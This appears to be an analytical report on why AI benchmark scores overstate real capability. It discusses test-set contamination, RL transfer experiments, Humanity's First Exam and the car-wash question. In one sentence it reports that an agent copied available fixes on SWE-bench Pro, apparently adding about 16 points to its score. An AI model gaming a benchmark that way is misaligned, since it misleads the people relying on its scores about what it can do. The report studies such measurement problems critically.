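Qin and colleagues also looked for contamination in four base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public test set, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including its options or context, along with the correct answer. They then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

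| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval (programming problems) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

Two of the four models kept nearly all of their scores. Even their small losses may overstate the leakage, because one of the benchmarks, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a single word. A model given one sentence can produce the other even if it was not in the training data.

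ERNIE fell from first place to last. Its loss of 16.6 points probably overstates how much contamination raised its score, since it could have answered some of the leaked questions without having seen them. On GSM8K its score fell from 91% to 17%, and it can almost certainly solve more than 17% of school arithmetic problems unaided. The method can also underestimate the effect, because a model may have learned a question that it doesn't write out, so a loss of 1.5 points is not an upper limit on what contamination added.

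These results show how much the problem can vary between developers, but they come from open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the same test on them.

### How laboratories choose training environments

Sutskever's premise was that teams take inspiration from evals when they build RL environments. Barber and Denain offer some evidence on this in Epoch AI's newsletter, for which they gathered the views of 18 people at laboratories and environment start-ups. They compare bug-fixing environments to SWE-bench Verified. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the people best at creating training tasks are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used".

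Interviewees also suggested other motives. A start-up founder said that laboratories focus on what is valuable and quantifiable, and expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Another founder had seen coding environments move beyond SWE-bench-style tasks towards the way software engineers work, with a code editor and a task tracker. These choices fit Karpathy's account that coverage follows economic value and ease of grading.

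Barber and Denain quote no interviewee who describes a team choosing environments to raise a published score. Their interviews are therefore direct evidence that some environments resemble benchmarks, but only indirect evidence that evals guide the choice. Environment companies often don't know how customers use their products, and laboratories build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evals can affect research priorities. This offers a little more support for Sutskever's view, because it implies that evals influence what laboratories work on, though not necessarily which environments they train on.

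For users, how closely a training environment resembles a benchmark matters more than why developers chose it. An environment built from GitHub bug reports narrows what a model practices in the same way whether a team chose it to raise a score or because bug reports are plentiful and easy to grade.

### How much of the gap inflated scores could explain

If the MaxxBench drops are taken at face value, benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well a model performs, even on work that closely resembles the benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 16.2% of the original tasks and 32.0% of the modified ones. A company that relied on the original score would see about twice as many failures as it expected. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failure rate rose by about half, from 24.2% to 37.5%. Both models still solved more than 60% of the modified tasks, so most of their measured ability carried over.

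Score inflation seems to vary too much to explain a gap that users notice across models. Detected leaks accounted for less than two points in two of the base models and up to 17 in another. Copying may have added about 16 points to one agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, but nothing to the score of an agent without access to the fixes. Faulty graders often lowered scores, so correcting them can make the gap harder to explain. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the corrected tasks, which is further from most people's experience of ordinary software work than 80% would be.

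Part of the difference may come from what the tests leave out. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject. The tasks are also narrow. Brand and Denain, who reviewed SWE-bench Verified for Epoch AI, say it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. A model's score on such tasks could be accurate, with no leaked answers or faulty graders, and the model could still do much worse on other work if its training on bug fixes did not transfer.

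## Whether training on some tasks improves others

The most direct way to test Sutskever's explanation against uneven coverage is to train a model on a known set of tasks and compare its gains on them with its gains on tasks known to be absent from its training. If the model gained 40 points on the training tasks and 10 on the others, transfer would be 25%. If Sutskever is right, transfer should stay low even when the training tasks are varied.

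Most published experiments fall short of this design because they use open models such as Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters are public but whose pretraining data is not. The researchers know which tasks they left out of RL, but not which of those tasks appeared in the pretraining data. RL on any subject can also raise the scores of a model that has only been pretrained, just by teaching it to give answers in the form a grader expects.

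### Changed versions of a practised task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, enough to follow instructions, then continued training it with either RL or SFT.

In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". In separate runs, the rules stayed the same and only what the model saw changed, from black suits to red, or from New York to other cities.

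| Change after training | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards shown in images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, streets shown in images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

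RL improved all six results and SFT lowered all six. The gains from RL were largest when only the appearance of the task changed. With new card values, the model still solved only about 15% of hands, although the arithmetic was the same kind. Its score on the new card values rose by 5.99 points when it could make up to ten attempts at a hand during training, with feedback from a checking program after each, but by only 0.48 points when it had one attempt.

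The experiment shows that RL taught the model more than memorized answers. But every test was a version of a task it had practised, so the results are little evidence of whether skill at the card game helps with other tasks. Some of the harm from SFT may come from the examples rather than the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the examples that the model imitates.

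### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems only. They trained one copy by RL, with a reward for correct answers, and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

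| Test | Subject | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four tests | Mathematics (practised) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
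| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After RL, the model improved on every test. The measured transfer depends heavily on ACPBench, where the model gained 54.7 points. Both kinds of training raised the ACPBench score to between 65% and 69%, which suggests that the original model could already answer many of the questions but lost marks for the form of its answers. On the other seven tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 8.4 points, about a third of the 26-point gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues' index, which is based on percentage gains, puts transfer to other reasoning tasks at about 80%, but the figure would be about 15% without ACPBench.

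A third is still a lot for training on a single subject, and it suggests that RL on mathematics teaches more than mathematics. But the result does not hold for every model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not its performance in every other subject.

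Since both models were trained on the same problems, the different results must come from the models themselves or from how they responded to the training. One difference is that Gemma-3-12B-IT had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen model had only been pretrained. Some of Qwen's apparent transfer may therefore simply reflect learning to answer in the right format, which Gemma could already do.

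### What the model already knew

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 problems from each domain, and another copy on all 18,000. They did this with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and found similar patterns.

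Training on other domains improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science, but its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it was trained on them directly. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other domains improved results much more on easy tests than on hard ones. Training on a mix of domains matched or beat training on a single domain on most tests, so learning one domain did not noticeably interfere with learning another.

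The researchers suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Text on mathematics, programming and science is plentiful, so RL on almost anything may draw out what the model already knows about them. If so, transfer between these subjects is partly due to how much of them the model saw in pretraining. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not count how often each domain appeared in the pretraining data. They also kept the version of each model with the best average across all the domains, which favours versions that transfer well.

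*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring their replies, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. But gains on open-ended tasks levelled off when training relied on a program that checks for correct answers, whatever tasks the models practised on. If the same is true of larger models, laboratories cannot rely on such programs to improve writing or advice.

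Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random rewards, or rewards for wrong answers, also produced significant gains, especially in Qwen models. This makes transfer harder to measure, because a model's improvement after practising mathematics is not enough to show that the mathematics caused it. A good experiment would include a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training with meaningless rewards, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

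Prior exposure does not explain every result. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics helped other subjects most, but mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training on others. In the six-domain study, it was among the easiest. The two studies used different models and measures, and the later one compares guaranteed minimum scores rather than observed ones. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) finds that the choice of training domain matters a lot, and proposes choosing domains by how much training on them improves performance in the others.

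Transfer also depends on how hard the training problems are and how long training lasts. When Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 training steps, so stopping earlier would have shown better transfer from the same run.

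### New abilities or better use of old ones

RL can raise a model's score without teaching it anything new, by making it more likely to use a method it already used occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models before and after RL in mathematics, and ran similar comparisons for programming and mathematics with images.

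The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the one-attempt score on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Researchers checked by hand 25 hard school arithmetic questions that the original model had solved and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of its success on those questions.

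Training can raise a model's one-attempt score while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its one-attempt score rises from 5% to 50%, but its score with 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%. A user who makes one attempt gains a great deal, although the model can now solve fewer problems.

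Later studies found exceptions to the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found the same crossing on AIME 2024 at 64 attempts for a 7-billion-parameter model, but none for a 32-billion-parameter model. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, RL increased the share solved even when models had many attempts. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues, who compared Qwen and Gemma, found that mathematics training improved Qwen's performance on BoxNet, a planning task on which it had seldom succeeded. Qwen's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

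The second group also examined how Qwen solved 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may have used some of these methods too rarely for them to appear, since a method used 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

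#### How one course of training can help and harm

The group's mathematical model explains how the same practice can improve one task and damage another. It assumes that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. After long training, the model keeps only the strategies that practice favoured most, and its original preferences among those remain in the same proportions. If it always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, its chance of success on a new task is

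P(success) = P₀(favoured and suitable) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the chance that the original model would choose such a strategy on that task.

Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30% and a diagram 20%. Training then makes it stop using diagrams, while keeping the other two methods in the same proportions. On a new task where only trial and error works, its success rate rises from 30% to 30/80 = 37.5%. On a task that needs a diagram, its success rate falls from 20% to zero, and further attempts no longer help. A model that started with a different mix of methods could gain more or less from the same training.

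This account is idealized, and real training seldom eliminates a strategy entirely. But it suggests that two tasks that look similar to a person can respond to training in opposite ways, because transfer depends on whether they need the same strategy. Training on one subject could also improve another that looks quite different, if checking a result or breaking a problem into steps helps with both.

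### Whether wider training transfers further

Developers who cannot predict which tasks share a strategy can train a model on many kinds of task and hope that it learns useful habits. The full version of the six-domain study provides early evidence on whether this works. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models on about 92,000 problems across the six domains and compared them with models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics. On LiveBench, a mixed test outside the six-domain training set, the broadly trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.3%, against 28.3% and 28.8% for two mathematics models. On IFEval, it scored 55.5%, against 55.3% and 38.3%.

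At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model had no clear advantage, and a model trained on mathematics and science beat it on both tests. The groups also used different training methods, and LiveBench contains reasoning and coding questions much like those in the broader training, so the comparison is only weak evidence that broader training helps.

Studies of agents test this more directly. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained models to do tasks on a computer's command line. Training on all of its eight task domains raised the solve rate on about 300 held-out tasks by 21.5 points, to 53.9%. Training on only two domains, debugging and system administration, also changed the agents' behaviour and improved their results in the other six. An agent that learns to inspect a file before editing it could plausibly use that habit in any of the eight.

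*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a training method that corrects an agent's attempts while it practises. The researchers trained on 160 variants of 20 task families from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for agents. The paper's figures show practised and unpractised task families side by side.

| Task families | Before | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families used for practice | 26.25% | 85.00% | 58.75 points | 80% |
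| Remaining families | 54.34% | 62.92% | 8.58 points | 19% |

The paper warns against reading the smaller gain as weaker transfer, because the unpractised families started from a higher score and had less room to improve. But the effect on them was still only about a quarter as large when measured by the share of failures removed, which allows for the higher starting score. Training also made the agent more reliable in these families, raising its average chance of succeeding on every one of up to four attempts from 43.62% to 54.48%.

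*Rufus-Air* (2026), a developers' report on their own model, describes similar gains from training on about 2,000 tasks in artificial tool-using environments. Scores rose 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on Tau2-Retail, two other tests of tool use. *Connect the Dots* (2026) claims only "a certain degree" of generalization to new domains for agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. All these tests involve the same general form of work as the training, and an agent that has learned to call tools in one setting has probably encountered much of what another setting requires.

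The clearest evidence that the number of training tasks itself matters comes from robots. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied how many tasks robots practised. The robots' control models got worse at unpractised tasks when they trained on only a few, but began to improve at them when they trained on more, provided that the training method used a value function of the kind Sutskever discussed. On LIBERO, a robot benchmark whose tasks differ much more from each other, training on more tasks made the decline smaller but did not produce improvement.

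The agent and robot results are better evidence for broader training than for the view that models can learn only what they practise. They give less reason to expect gains on unfamiliar work, because breadth helped most when the new tasks resembled the training tasks. In Claw-Eval, a developer would still gain far more from training on the missing task families than from relying on transfer from other families.

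### A small network with a completely known task

A researcher can remove uncertainty about pretraining by building the entire task and starting with untrained networks. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) does this with an artificial game. Each board has five slots. Four records each add a number to one slot, and the sum in the first slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The switch determines the chances that the next board will be low, neutral or high, and the network has to predict those chances.

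A network therefore needs the sum in the first slot and a memory of earlier boards, but not the other four sums. Tsiokos tested what the network had learned using probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Before training, a probe recovered the first sum on 26–37% of boards, and the others about equally often. After training, it recovered the first on 97–98% and the others on only 5–10%. Some information about the other four remained, since a more powerful probe still recovered them 38% of the time, down from about 60%. In another version of the game, where a prediction could depend on any slot, probes recovered all five sums on 88–95% of boards.

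Training made the network's internal information fit the training task and made other information harder to retrieve. This illustrates on a small scale how training on one task could leave little for another task to build on. The experiment does not directly measure transfer, because Tsiokos did not train the same networks on a second game.

The networks' average error was also very low. It was between 0.00007 and 0.0003 bits by a standard measure of the distance between predicted and true probabilities, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that ignored earlier boards. But on the worst of 576 specially constructed sequences, they misplaced about a quarter of the total probability, as large an error as mistaking "on" for "off". In later runs, three networks misread 473 boards between them, 433 of them close to the boundaries between low, neutral and high.

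Sparse coverage in training could explain some of these failures. For example, eight neutral boards in a row occur by chance only about once in 65,000 times. When Tsiokos added long neutral sequences to the training, errors on such sequences were smaller than in earlier runs, although other settings had also changed. None of the nine networks met all the criteria for reliable prediction.

Other experiments kept the training data the same but changed how a network used its information. Three networks also learned to output the sums but did not use that output for their predictions, and they misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Feeding the output into the predictions reduced the errors to 117, 43 and 39. Errors also depended on how the sums were represented. Networks that received exact sums with a separate input for each possible value misread at most two boards, while those that received the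 same sums as ordinary fractions misread between 10 and 317.

In the most striking case, a component correctly calculated the sums for all 1,555 possible sequences of additions to a slot. After one training step on the prediction task, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right in the three runs. When Tsiokos prevented the prediction training from changing the component, it still got all 1,555 right.

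These comparisons are good evidence that uneven coverage cannot explain every failure in this game. It is unknown how far the result applies to language models. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and no pretraining, and Tsiokos trained only three per condition. Tsiokos is the sole author of the study, which is a preprint, and also developed the theory that motivated the game's design.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

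Transfer experiments seem to conflict with a familiar pattern in published results, that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarize such a pattern with a common factor:

score of model i on benchmark j ≈ aⱼ + bⱼ × fᵢ

Each model has one number, f, for its general level, while a and b describe how hard a benchmark is and how strongly its scores depend on f. If this formula fits well, one number predicts most of a model's scores.

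A single factor could describe the differences between models perfectly even if every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at counting objects in pictures. A good fit therefore would not mean that models are evenly capable.

A common factor across benchmark scores does not show that training on one task improves others. Suppose a developer adds new mathematics and programming environments every year, and its successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics and 30%, 50% and 70% in programming. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated even if practice in one subject does nothing for the other. Public scores from successive models can't distinguish this case from real transfer, because developers change the amount of computation, the pretraining data and the RL environments at the same time.

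Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested two SimpleRL models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters that another group had trained by RL on mathematics. The larger model scored higher on all 17 tests, including many outside mathematics. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it scored 76.8%, while the smaller model scored 49.6%. Its developers had not given it extra programming practice in RL, so broad improvements do not require separate RL environments for every subject.

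This improvement came with a larger model rather than more mathematics practice, so it doesn't show transfer from RL either. A larger model may generalize better, or it may absorb more of the many subjects in its pretraining text. The general improvement did not extend to zebra puzzles. Both SimpleRL models scored about 1% on them, while models trained on all six domains, which included such puzzles, scored 39% and 45%.

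*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues against treating benchmark scores as signs of one underlying trait. It notes that models rank differently on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and on LMArena, where people choose the answers they prefer. This shows that a single score leaves out a lot, but it is weak evidence against a common factor. Such a factor can explain most differences in scores without determining every ranking, and people's preferences reflect style as well as ability. The paper recommends measuring how a model's success falls as tasks become harder, which an average score doesn't show.

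Most likely, both causes contribute. Larger or better pretrained models improve across many subjects at once, and developers add further gains by training directly on the subjects that matter to them. For any commercial model, people outside the company that made it don't know how much each cause contributed.

### What small open models can show about frontier systems

The language models in these RL experiments mostly have between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, and many of the controlled runs used a few thousand to tens of thousands of problems. These experiments are enough to show that training on mathematics can improve a model's performance in other subjects, so RL does not always produce a narrow specialist. Such training can also make a model worse elsewhere, so a higher mathematics score does not guarantee broader ability.

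These studies don't show how much transfer occurs in the leading commercial models. Model size changes some results. On the AIME 2024 contest, the original model overtook its trained version at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. The variety of training environments may matter more. If the robot result extends to language models, a laboratory that trains on thousands of different environments could get much better transfer than an academic group with six domains. But such a laboratory will also have trained its models on more of the tasks that outsiders use as tests, which makes it easier to mistake the effect of direct training for transfer.

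A laboratory has the records needed to test whether training on some tasks improves others. It could exclude every environment for one occupation, such as insurance claims adjusting, from a full-scale training run and search the pretraining data for similar work. It could then publish the model's scores on that occupation before and after RL.

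## Why strong models fail easy tasks

Outsiders can't inspect the training records of the leading models, but they can ask those models easy questions and study the wrong answers. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but uses it only some of the time, or because a misleading detail in the question leads it to the wrong answer.

A tester can often tell these cases apart. Repeating the question shows whether the model succeeds some of the time. If it fails every time, the tester can remove the misleading detail or have the model set out the problem before answering. If the model then succeeds, it already had the ability.

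According to the coverage explanation, models lack abilities for tasks that their training left out. A model can also have an ability but use it inconsistently, and an average score hides this. When a misleading detail makes a model fail a task it can otherwise do, the likely cause is poor generalization, in which the model applies a learned rule that usually works to a case where it doesn't.

### Humanity's First Exam

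Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure how consistently models do simple things. It has 544 prompts in 20 categories, including counting objects, simple arithmetic and following strict formatting instructions. Of the prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One seed shows a neon sign, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

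Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Their main measure, family pass^4, applies the pass^k idea to a whole family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives the rule: a model earns credit for a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four on each of the four prompts. If p₁ to p₄ are its chances of success on the four prompts, and attempts are independent, then

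family pass^4 = average over families of (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

The companion measure, family pass@4, represents what a model can do at its best. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean solving each of the four prompts at least once or solving any one of them. The meaning of a high score depends on which definition applies.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

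Some of this drop occurs because the rule is strict and gives a model 16 chances to fail in each family. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly over all prompts, it would have completed 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It completed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. If nearly all the errors fell in the 7.6% of families it didn't complete (about ten families), it was wrong on roughly 2.2 / 7.6 = 29% of attempts in those families.

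An error rate of 29% could come from a model that has the ability but uses it inconsistently, so that it occasionally misses each prompt in a family. It could also come from a model that almost always misses one prompt in four because it lacks something that variation requires. Astra's family pass@4 score of 100% rules out the second possibility if the metric requires a model to solve all four prompts, but not if solving one is enough.

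#### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Kelly and colleagues selected the seeds in May and June 2026. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite. Because the designers chose questions that models fail, the exam's failure rates will be higher than the rates for simple questions in ordinary use.

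A question could pass the filter even if models usually answered it correctly. With 20 attempts per candidate, a question that every model answered correctly 95% of the time would have had a 64% chance of producing at least one error and passing. At 99%, the chance would have been 18%. The filter could also favour newer models, because it excluded questions that only they would fail.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each final seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, although its score covers the variations as well as the seeds. This suggests that the best models make fewer mistakes than people here. People might still be more consistent, depending on how they would do under the 16-answer rule. A rater who slipped at random on 9.2% of answers would complete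 only about 21% of families, but one who found a few particular questions confusing would complete many more.

### Errors in visual perception

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Prompts with images make up 58% of the exam, so their error rate was at least about twice that of text-only prompts.

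Kelly and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons about the wrong scene. For example, if it counts only three of the four mugs without steam, checking its arithmetic won't correct the mistake.

The part of the coverage explanation that depends on verifiable rewards does not explain these errors well. Developers could easily build practice tasks, because a program can draw any number of mugs, put steam over some of them and grade the count. The other part of Karpathy's account, that laboratories train for what they consider valuable, fits better, since few customers pay for counting mugs. But models have also trained on a great many images, and a person with comparable experience of pictures could count the objects in them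 without special lessons. Sutskever describes this kind of failure to transfer skills.

Clock reading is an older example of an easy task that models mostly could not do. Alek Safar's ClockBench, from September 2025, tested 11 models on reading analogue clocks with varied designs. People read about 89% of the clocks correctly, and the best model read about 13%. When a model read the time correctly, it could usually also add hours or convert the time to another zone, so the obstacle was reading the clock rather than doing the arithmetic. These scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

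### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The original post showed four chat assistants recommending a walk.

Opper, an AI start-up, then put the question to 53 models, making each choose between walking and driving and giving it space to explain its reasoning. Its founder summarized the results in a post, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. On a single run, 42 models chose walking. Opper then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose driving every time. GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model chose walking all ten times.

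For most of these models, therefore, inconsistency does not explain the failure. A majority vote over several attempts would help GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 would still get the wrong answer. A single run can also mislead, as with GLM-4.7, which failed the first time and then succeeded on six of ten attempts.

The question is also harder for people than it looks. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people surveyed chose driving, a better result than 48 of the 53 models. Some respondents may have clicked without reading carefully, but others probably followed the same cue as the models, which is that people normally walk 50 metres.

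#### Evidence that the ability was present

The models' explanations suggest that they had the relevant knowledge. In Opper's *1x run results*, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommends walking and adds that this will make it easy to transport the car to the wash. The explanation mentions moving the car but does not connect this with the choice.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had a model write down the situation and then the task before it answered whether to drive to a car wash. This gave the model no new information. In one set of 20 trials, the model correctly recommended driving 17 times, and each time it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as something for the person to do.

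A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the same technique with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside longer prompts like those companies use in products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. A user could therefore see a failure that a test with a short prompt would miss.

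Tang's *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, extends the same diagnosis to more kinds of questions. Models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement. Tang argues that they have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it because the usual answer to similar questions is so strongly established. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias: the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car.

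### Whether the purpose of the trip decides the answer

A correct answer to the car-wash question may be as misleading as a wrong one. A model may recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving in questions like this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the errand. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the sensible answer is to walk.

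The researchers first examined seven models whose parameters are public, which let them calculate the probability of each answer directly. They defined a score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that a positive s favours walking. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for washing the car and once for fetching coffee. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, s would stay below zero at every distance for the car wash. In all seven models it instead fell with distance much as it did for coffee:

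s for the car wash ≈ s for coffee + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative shift. For example, Qwen3-32B had a score of 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. For a car wash at the same distance, the score was 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The purpose of the trip made a large difference to the odds, but walking still won easily. The model began to favour driving to the car wash only at two kilometres.

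At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings of the question tested. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but its score also fell with distance. Its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee was 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a modest shift was enough to produce the right answer.

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to compare the influence of distance and purpose. In the six failing models, changing the distance to 100 kilometres had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the errand to buying coffee. With vaguer replacements, the ratio ranged from only 1.2 to 19. Because the ratio depends so much on the replacement wording, the researchers draw no conclusion from its exact value and rely on the distance curves instead.

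#### Applying a requirement where there is none

To test commercial models, the researchers wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ by a word or two, such as whether someone is moving a couch or a lamp, and that change reverses the action human raters prefer. Selectivity is the rate at which a model chooses the more demanding action when the scenario requires it, minus the rate at which it does so when the scenario doesn't, so a model that ignores the difference scores zero.

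| Model or group | Demanding action when required | Demanding action when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first of the ten models on a test with only the first kind of scenario, but it ranked fourth when both kinds were counted. All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

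A structured prompt can correct a model's answer to the car-wash question without making the model better at judging when the car matters. Li and colleagues tried three ways of making four models reason more carefully, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. When GPT-5.4 had to list the conditions for reaching the goal, it missed no fewer requirements, and it applied requirements that weren't there 5 percentage points more often.

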